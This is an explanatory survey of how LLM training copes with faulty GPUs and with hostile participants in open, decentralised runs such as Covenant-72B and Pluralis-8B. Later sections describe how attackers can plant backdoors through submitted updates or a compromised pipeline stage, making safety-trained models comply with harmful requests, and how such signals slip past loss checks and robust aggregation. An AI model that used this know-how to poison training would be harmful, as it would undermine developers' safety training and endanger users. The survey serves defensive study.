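In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in more detail. They took error patterns from a model of NVIDIA's H100 chip and applied them to one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 training runs of small GPT-2 models. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal. But when training used FP16, which has fewer exponent bits than bfloat16, and the faulty GPU made an error at every opportunity, 5% of the runs ended with a perplexity above 192, compared with the normal 28.54. Some runs got worse without producing any NaNs, so checking for NaNs would not have exposed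 the fault.

The two studies disagree about where errors do the most harm. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the finished gradient entries hardly mattered, because averaging over 16 GPUs divides them by 16 and momentum smooths them further. Errors in a layer's output, or in the gradients passed between layers, did more harm because they spread through the rest of the worker's calculation before the averaging. Altenbernd and colleagues used only one GPU, so nothing diluted their gradient errors, and their error patterns were simpler. It remains unclear whether the forward or backward pass is more vulnerable in a large run.

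Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that the effect of a forward error depends on which operation it occurs in. In the attention part of a language model, each word has a "query", which the model compares with the "keys" of other words to decide how much each should count. It then combines those words' "values" in these proportions. Errors in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest increase at the end of training. Errors in the values and in several later operations caused high spikes in the loss that soon faded. An engineer who watches only for spikes would therefore miss the most harmful errors.

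In the backward pass, the operation mattered less than the size of the gradients. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, has a 0 in the exponent bit that stands for 16. Flipping this bit to 1 multiplies the gradient by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Xia and colleagues multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which scales every gradient by the same factor, then divide the gradients by 2¹⁵ before clipping. During the backward pass, the example gradient becomes 2⁻⁵, and the same exponent bit is now 1. Flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536, which leaves one entry close to zero and does little harm. The highest exponent bit is 0 for every number below 2, so a flip there remains dangerous.

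### Checksums on matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. There is a second way to get these sums. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by this column gives

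1 · 11 + 2 · 15 = 41  
3 · 11 + 4 · 15 = 93

If a chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 97 and the check fails. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes only 17 million.

With real numbers, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, and bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits. These differences hide small errors. GPUs usually add up the products in 32-bit precision and then round the result to 16 bits, so AEGIS takes its sums before the rounding. In tests, artificial errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for a checksum of the rounded numbers to detect them as reliably.

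This may help explain why Ma and colleagues could not get checksums to work reliably on their defective machines. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest instead that those faults lay outside the circuits for matrix multiplication.

AEGIS applies a similar test to attention. Each word's attention weights add up to 1, so in the backward pass the gradients of the values must have the same column totals as the gradients from the next operation. Comparing these totals once therefore checks several steps of the calculation.

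AEGIS treats a failed checksum only as a sign of a possible fault. It saves the row with the largest discrepancy and the inputs needed to recompute it. The GPU repeats that small calculation later, while it waits for data from other GPUs. If the bits differ from the saved result, AEGIS reports a fault.

### Comparing work that training repeats anyway

The backward pass needs many intermediate results from the forward pass. To save memory, engineers often discard these results and recompute them when needed. Park, Kim and colleagues observe in *SpareTrain* that much of the forward pass therefore already runs twice. If the GPU performs the same operations in the same order, the two results should be identical to the last bit.

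AEGIS reduces each array of results to a short fingerprint, so it doesn't need to keep both copies. Each bit of the fingerprint is 1 if an odd number of the corresponding bits in the array's numbers are 1, so a single flipped bit always changes it. In one case, a stored number changed by one bit between the two passes and the memory's own error correction did not react, but the fingerprints differed.

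This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other six. The comparison can miss a fault that produces the same wrong result twice, but a checksum may catch it because it calculates the sum in a different way. ByteDance's engineers used other tests to find one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS did not monitor. AEGIS also issued 21 separate warnings about unusual checksums. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and three others, from different GPUs early in training, were probably false alarms.

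AEGIS kept the slowdown in production training to 0.86%, partly by running checksums on only a sample of the products. Park and colleagues instead execute every operation twice. Using the repeated forward pass and idle GPU time keeps their overhead to 3–14% compared with unprotected training.

### Replay and rollback

Engineers can also repeat a whole step when something looks wrong, using the starting point, data and random numbers that the training system saved. If the second run gives the same bits, the data or the optimiser probably caused the anomaly. If the bits differ, a machine made an error in one of the runs.

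Google used this method for its next generations of models. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip to find the faulty one. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of these repetitions revealed a real hardware error, or about one step in 6,700. The other 94% were false alarms, but each wasted only one step. Finding a faulty machine now took a few minutes, compared with up to many hours on earlier runs.

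Altenbernd and colleagues measured how much of the damage a repeated step can undo. Their detector looks for sudden changes in the size of the parameter changes, taking the norm of the gradient into account, and slows training by about 1%. They injected faults about once every 100 steps, each lasting up to five steps, and recorded the loss after 10,000 steps:

| Model size | No faults | Faults | Faults, with suspicious steps repeated |
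|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million parameters | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

When no steps were repeated, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. Repeating steps removed the damage, but the researchers switched the fault off during each repeat, and a real chip might make the same error again.

Xia and colleagues combine several of these methods. They compute the queries and keys twice and compare fingerprints, because errors there are hard to notice later. For the other forward operations, they measure how much each worker's signal grows from one point to the next and compare this growth with the median of the other workers. If a worker stands out, they repeat the step. This applies a robust rule to one number per worker, which takes much less computation than a median over all the parameters. It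 caught 85% of large errors in one model and 67% in another, but only 35% and 15% of small ones.

With errors in almost every step, unprotected training diverged, while the full method kept the final loss within 0.001 of normal. It slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on the other. Here, too, the faults were turned off during the repetition.

When engineers discover an error only after it has affected the model, they have to roll back to an earlier checkpoint. Crash-recovery tools restore checkpoints quickly, but they generally assume that the surviving machines compute correctly. Aljbab and Barrak (2026) state this assumption for the eight recovery methods they compare in *FAILBENCH*. A checkpoint saved after a silent error contains the error. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that visibly disturbs one step in 10,000 can spoil ten or more checkpoints before anyone notices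 it. Finding the faulty GPU by rerunning the training could take nearly three times the computation of the whole run.

To narrow the search, their system, SDCHunter, divides the cluster into two halves that train on the same batch, and compares fingerprints wherever one group of layers passes its results to the next. Once it finds a difference, the engineers remove the affected machines and resume training, usually within an hour. They then search offline for the first wrong array and trace it to a particular GPU. SDCHunter has resolved 40 incidents.

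In an earlier case, ByteDance's engineers restarted a run ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in six of the runs, often at different steps. This inconsistency suggested a faulty chip. The K2-Horizon spikes, however, kept returning at nearly the same step, which suggested that they came from the saved state and the data.

Like DRACO's vote, all of this depends on healthy machines producing identical bits from the same input. Zheng and colleagues found that making training repeatable changed the time per step by no more than 0.01%. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists strict repeatability among the design requirements for Google's chips because it helps engineers detect failures.

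### How a faulty chip differs from a Byzantine worker

These defences replicate only some of the work, whereas state machine replication repeats all of it. DRACO needs 2f + 1 copies of each gradient because f Byzantine workers can agree on the same false value. Faulty chips don't coordinate, and two of them are unlikely to produce exactly the same wrong bits, so two copies are usually enough to reveal an error. A third is needed only when the two disagree. Chip errors also aren't adapted to the aggregation rule or designed to stay just below a detection threshold.

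On the other hand, the errors are not independent. Every fault that AEGIS found recurred on the same GPU, seconds to days later. One GPU passed all the offline tests after a restart, but the fault returned a month later. Repeating a step on the same chip may correct that step, but the engineers still have to find and remove the chip. If a chip always fails on a particular input, only a different chip can compute the right answer.

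An error can also spread before any averaging. In tensor parallelism, if one GPU computes its part of a layer wrongly, the error enters the sum at full weight and reaches the whole group. In pipeline parallelism, a wrong result passes to the GPUs that hold the next layers. A robust aggregation rule receives only the group's finished vector. In the earlier run on 2,048 GPUs, one faulty GPU would spoil one of 256 vectors. If a much larger model needed 1,024 GPUs for each copy, one faulty GPU would spoil one of only two vectors, and no rule could identify the correct one. Checks inside the group avoid this problem because they compare a calculation with a repeat of it or with a checksum.

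AEGIS runs most of these checks on the GPU being checked. This is reasonable for a chip that makes occasional mistakes, since the chip is unlikely to also produce a matching checksum or fingerprint by chance. But a hostile worker could report that every check had passed.

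## Training runs open to untrusted participants

The owner of a data centre can remove a faulty GPU, repeat its work or shuffle the data among the workers. Some recent projects have given up this control and let strangers train a language model together over the internet. A stranger can send anything, leave at any time and return under a new name, so these runs fit the Byzantine model more closely than training in any data centre does.

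### Local training and pseudo-gradients

Home internet connections are too slow for workers to exchange gradients at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts typical upload speeds at around 60 megabits per second. At that speed, workers can exchange 32-bit gradients within ten minutes only if the model has no more than about 600 million parameters. For a model with 72 billion parameters, each exchange would take about 20 hours.

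The workers therefore train alone for many steps between exchanges. Worker i starts from the shared parameters x, takes a fixed number of local steps on its own data and ends up with its own parameters, xᵢ. It then sends the difference, called a pseudo-gradient:

Δᵢ = x − xᵢ

The shared model moves by the average of these differences, multiplied by an outer learning rate α:

x ← x − α · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

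In the one-parameter example with input 2 and correct output 6, three local steps with γ = 0.05 take x from 1 to 1.8, then 2.28, then 2.568. The worker then sends 1 − 2.568 = −1.568.

The lemma about averages applies to pseudo-gradients too, so one Byzantine worker can still move the model anywhere. Adam no longer limits the damage, because each worker now runs it locally. With a learning rate of 0.00012, 30 honest Adam steps move a parameter by roughly 0.0036 at most, but a Byzantine worker doesn't have to run Adam.

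In a run with 30 local steps per round, each vector a worker sends also influences the model as much as 30 ordinary steps would, and nobody else sees the intermediate results.

### How Covenant-72B selected its contributors

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens in what was the largest open run when it finished. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. They expected each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own crypto token.

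In each round, a participant trained for 20 minutes, taking 30 steps on about 11.8 million tokens in total. It then compressed its pseudo-gradient by a factor of more than 146, mainly by sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries. It kept the rest in a buffer and added them to later rounds. The exchange took 70 seconds on average.

Participants put their compressed vectors in cloud storage that everyone could read. A validator chose up to 20 vectors, and every participant downloaded them and computed the same average. Each machine receives the vectors separately and can inspect or rescale them, which it can't do in a ring all-reduce. Sharing one download location also makes equivocation, or sending different vectors to different machines, harder.

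A median would not have worked well here. Each participant sends only one entry in 64, so for most parameters the majority of participants send nothing, and a missing entry counts as zero. The median would then be zero unless more than half the participants happened to choose the same entry.

Covenant-72B relied instead on a selection system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) had introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* and tested on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The validator works through several checks:

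1. **Loss:** It measures the model's loss on a small random sample of data, applies a scaled-down version of one submission, and measures the loss again. The score is the reduction.
2. **Assigned data:** Each participant has to train on a particular portion of the data. The validator checks whether the submission lowers the loss more on that portion than on other data.
3. **Ranking:** Loss scores vary widely from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the participants it has just tested. It updates a long-term rating from these rankings, as chess organisations do after a tournament.
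4. **Basic checks:** It looks at whether submissions arrive on time and in the right format, and compares a few parameters of each participant's model with its own copy.

The second check keeps a running average, counting each win as +1 and each loss as −1. If the assigned data win 80% of the comparisons, the average approaches 0.6. If a participant ignored its assigned data, those data should win about half the comparisons, giving an average near zero. In the 2025 design, the validator multiplies this average by the rating to get the final score. Each failed basic check cuts the average by a quarter, so ten failures in a row leave less than 6% of it.

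Before averaging, the recipients scale the chosen updates relative to the median norm of those updates. This is like clipping each update, but with a threshold that follows the typical norm. Because the recipients do the scaling, a hostile sender can't skip it.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted vectors in each round and 16.9 contributed to the model. At least 70 different accounts contributed during the run. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on almost twice as many tokens in a data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the finished model scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. The run shows that the system can produce a usable model with open participation, but it was not a controlled test against attackers.

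### The threats these checks stop

Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the project that developed Gauntlet, describes an attack on the live system one Christmas Day. Someone disrupted the whole project by sending pseudo-gradients with very large values. The developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem and then strengthened the defences.

Ratings alone can't prevent such an attack, since a participant can behave well until the validator selects it and then send one enormous vector. Lidin and colleagues describe this risk in their 2025 paper, and the run they report countered it by scaling every vector to the same length and using only the signs of the combined result. In Covenant-72B, the participants averaged the scaled vectors without taking signs. In an average of 17 vectors of equal length, one vector can shift the result by only about 6% of that length.

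The assigned-data check is meant to catch people who want payment without doing the work. A copied vector lowers the loss as much as the original, so it passes the first check. But it wasn't computed from the copier's assigned data, and the running average gradually exposes this. The same goes for someone who registers several accounts and submits the same vector from all of them.

According to Learn Bittensor, some participants earned a high score and then switched off their machines while their reputation lasted. The check for missing submissions now catches this. The validator always includes the current contributors among those it checks, so it can quickly replace any who stop submitting.

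The checks are less strict about the method a participant uses. A participant who processes more data than the standard program does, or improves the program's settings, gets a better score. That participant is not honest in the strict sense, but their update is more useful than the prescribed one. Gauntlet scores the result, so it doesn't need updates to match bit for bit, as DRACO's vote and the checks for faulty chips do.

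### Harm that does not show in the loss

The loss check measures only one aspect of a submission. If the validator applies a small multiple β of Δ, the reduction in loss is approximately

β · ⟨g, Δ⟩

where g is the gradient on the validator's sample. Only the part of Δ that points along g affects the score. Suppose an honest submission has length 1 and points exactly along g. An attacker could send a vector of the same length with a component of 0.5 in some other direction, at right angles to g. The useful component would still be 0.87, so the score would fall by only 13%. In a simulation of the 2025 system, a participant that processed twice the usual amount of data clearly outranked the others, so an attacker with extra computing power could probably make up the difference.

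The validator also tests only some of the participants in each round. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, it tested five while 15 contributed, so most vectors entered the average based on their senders' past results.

A small bias in the same direction every round can add up, as it can in ordinary training. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) provides evidence of this in language models, with the roles reversed. Honest participants want to prove later that a model was trained on their data, so they mark their text with a faint statistical pattern that the model picks up. The server is the adversary, and it tries to filter out the marked updates with a strong robust aggregation rule.

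That rule removed the existing watermarks the researchers tested. They then designed updates that differ slightly but consistently from unmarked ones, and these survived. When 3.3% of the data carried the mark, a detection test on the finished model gave a p-value of 0.018, meaning that a model not trained on the marked text would show a signal this strong less than 2% of the time. At 13.3%, the p-value was about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The watermark helps participants whose data is later misused, but it does not protect the training run. The result implies that a harmful signal of similar size could get past a robust rule too.

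A backdoor planted by a participant may not show in the loss, just like one from poisoned documents. The participant also has more control, because it can choose its whole update rather than just some text. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang et al.) tested such backdoors on three language models that already had safety training. One hostile participant could plant a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests 80% of the time, without reducing its ordinary performance. The defences detected only 7% of the attacks.

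### When participants hold different parts of the model

Covenant-72B required expensive machines because every participant held the whole model. Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, was open to much smaller machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer GPUs, helped train the model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the training loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre.

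The system uses pipeline parallelism with seven stages, and each worker holds the layers for only one stage. A program called the trainer sends a sequence of text to a worker in the first stage, which returns activations, the numbers that the next layers take as input. The trainer forwards these to a worker in the second stage, and so on to the last stage, where the loss is computed. The gradients then travel back through the same workers in reverse order.

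Several workers hold copies of each pipeline stage, but they process different sequences. If one returns false activations, no other worker has computed the same activations to compare or average them with. Workers in later stages calculate correctly on the false input, so their gradients are wrong too. During the backward pass, a false gradient likewise corrupts the gradients of workers in earlier stages. One Byzantine worker can therefore corrupt the updates of honest workers, which the usual count of f Byzantine workers does not account for.

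The number of affected sequences grows with the number of stages. Pluralis Research, the company behind the run, operated the first and last stages itself, which left five open to contributors. If a tenth of the work in each of these five went to Byzantine workers, 41% of the sequences (1 − 0.9⁵) would pass through at least one. If each worker held the whole model instead, a tenth of the updates would be bad.

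Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage also average 5% of their parameters, weighted by the number of sequences each has processed. Contributors can't falsify the averages directly because only Pluralis's own machines compute them, but they can send false values, and a weighted average gives no protection against that.

Pluralis relied mainly on controlling who could take part. Its Authorizer service checks each new machine's hardware and connection, verifies that it runs an unmodified copy of the software and gives it a signed, short-lived credential. Other workers refuse connections from machines without one, and Pluralis can exclude a worker by not renewing it. Workers also shut themselves down if they find invalid values in their gradients. These checks work well against accidental faults, but a hostile owner controls the machine running the software and may find a way around them. Avraham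 and colleagues acknowledge that this run still depended on specific Pluralis machines.

### Checking the signals between stages

*Sentinel* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for split models, developed by researchers at the same company. It places trusted verifiers between the stages, so that all activations and gradients pass through them. The verifiers keep a running average of the signals from each stage and measure how far each new signal is from it, without repeating the workers' calculations. They use four measures of distance, including the share of entries whose sign differs from that of the average.

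Honest activations also differ from the average because every text is different, so the verifiers first measure the normal range in a warm-up period with honest workers only. If the middle half of the normal distances lies between 0.8 and 1.2, with a median of 1.0, the standard limit allows a deviation from the median of 1.5 times the width of that interval, or 0.6. Any distance below 0.4 or above 1.6 then raises an alarm. The lower limit catches a worker that skips its work and returns the running average, because its distance is zero. The system later adjusts the limits to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

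The verifiers ban a worker after five violations, or immediately if a distance is 100 times the limit, and they remove one violation from its record after 100 clean steps. When they flag a signal, they also tell the verifiers of later stages to ignore anomalies in the same batch, so that honest workers aren't blamed for false input from an earlier stage.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on as many as 176 workers and tried more than 75 attack set-ups. The attackers sent constants, random numbers, outdated values, signals with reversed signs, or subtle shifts modelled on *A Little Is Enough*. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attackers it caught with the share of its accusations that were correct, was consistently above 90%. Strong attacks were the easiest to detect, while some weak ones got through but did little harm to the validation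 loss. The researchers also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that undetected workers have a negligible effect on convergence.

These results depend on honest first and last stages, a trustworthy warm-up and verifiers, and an honest majority in every stage. They also cover only attacks meant to disrupt training, not backdoors. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), the attacker controls one middle stage while an existing model is fine-tuned and has no direct access to the text. The attacker could still plant a trigger word that lowered the model's alignment score from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training. The experiment did not test this attack against SENTINEL, so it is unclear whether the verifiers would detect it.

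Another option is to repeat some of the work. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a model split across workers. A validator picks one at random, recomputes its results and compares them. Workers earn a fixed amount for each backward pass and don't know when the validator is watching. This deters people who cheat for money, because they have to cheat repeatedly to gain much. If the validator watches one of 100 workers each period, a cheat has an even chance of being watched within 69 periods. But Dolatabadi and colleagues object that a saboteur may need only a few steps to do damage.

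### Why f means little when accounts are free

All the guarantees for robust rules assume at most f Byzantine workers among n. In a data centre, n is the number of machines the owner installed, but in an open run one person can register many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If 50 honest people take part and an attacker registers 60 accounts, the attacker has the majority. No choice of f helps unless the attacker must spend money or some other resource on each additional account.

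Covenant-72B requires participants to do useful work to gain influence. A new account has no record and must outperform others to be selected. To fill ten of the 20 places, an attacker would need at least 80 B200 GPUs, if each account needs eight, and would have to keep up with the other applicants. Assuming a limit on f therefore means assuming a limit on how much computing power the attacker can afford.

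The payment rule in the 2025 system also discourages participants from splitting their machines across several accounts. Payments are proportional to the square of the difference between a participant's score and the lowest score. If that difference grew in proportion to computing power, ten machines working as one account would earn 10² = 100 units, while ten separate accounts would earn ten units in total. But every selected account has the same weight in the average, so ten selected accounts have ten times as much influence on the model as one. Someone who wants to damage the model rather than earn money therefore still has a reason to split.

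Payment can't deter an attacker who doesn't care about the money. Stake, a sum of tokens that a participant can lose, at least makes misconduct cost something. On Bittensor, validators must provide stake and face penalties for dishonest or faulty work. Penalties only work if somebody detects the misconduct, and a wealthy attacker can buy more stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) proposes linking rewards more closely to performance, but in its calculations this hardly changed how strongly validators' rewards followed their stake.

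Pluralis uses admission rules instead. Every participant has to authenticate, so the company can ban a person's identity as well as a single machine, and it limits how many contributors can join in a given period. These rules protect the run only to the extent that a banned person finds it hard to get another identity.

### Who checks the validator

A corrupt validator can do harm without sending a bad vector itself. It can give honest participants low scores, which *PoCQ* (2026) calls bad-mouthing, and select an attacker's accounts instead. If those accounts fill all 20 places, scaling the vectors to their median norm doesn't help, because the attacker controls the median too.

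Bittensor normally combines the scores of several validators. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, however, a single validator, the one with the most stake, chose the list of contributors and told newcomers where to download the model. Lidin and colleagues did this for simplicity and wrote that later versions could decentralise both tasks. Until then, that validator is a trusted server in the theory's sense, even though it does not compute the average.

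A dispute in April 2026 showed that the network itself can be a single point of failure. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI, which led the 72-billion-parameter run, had left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the network and had suspended payments to Covenant AI's projects. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves said he had no power to suspend payments and had only sold tokens like any other holder, but he did not answer the broader claim about control. Neither side alleged that anyone had tampered with the model.

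*Teutonic is live*, an article in the community newsletter TAO Daily, reports that Steeves replaced Gauntlet with a contest after the company left. The contest started with a model of 0.9 billion parameters. Participants now try to achieve a lower loss than the current best model, and a model that succeeds replaces it completely. This removes the averaging step and its vulnerability to a single large vector. But if the winning model contains a backdoor that doesn't affect the loss, no honest contributions remain to dilute it.
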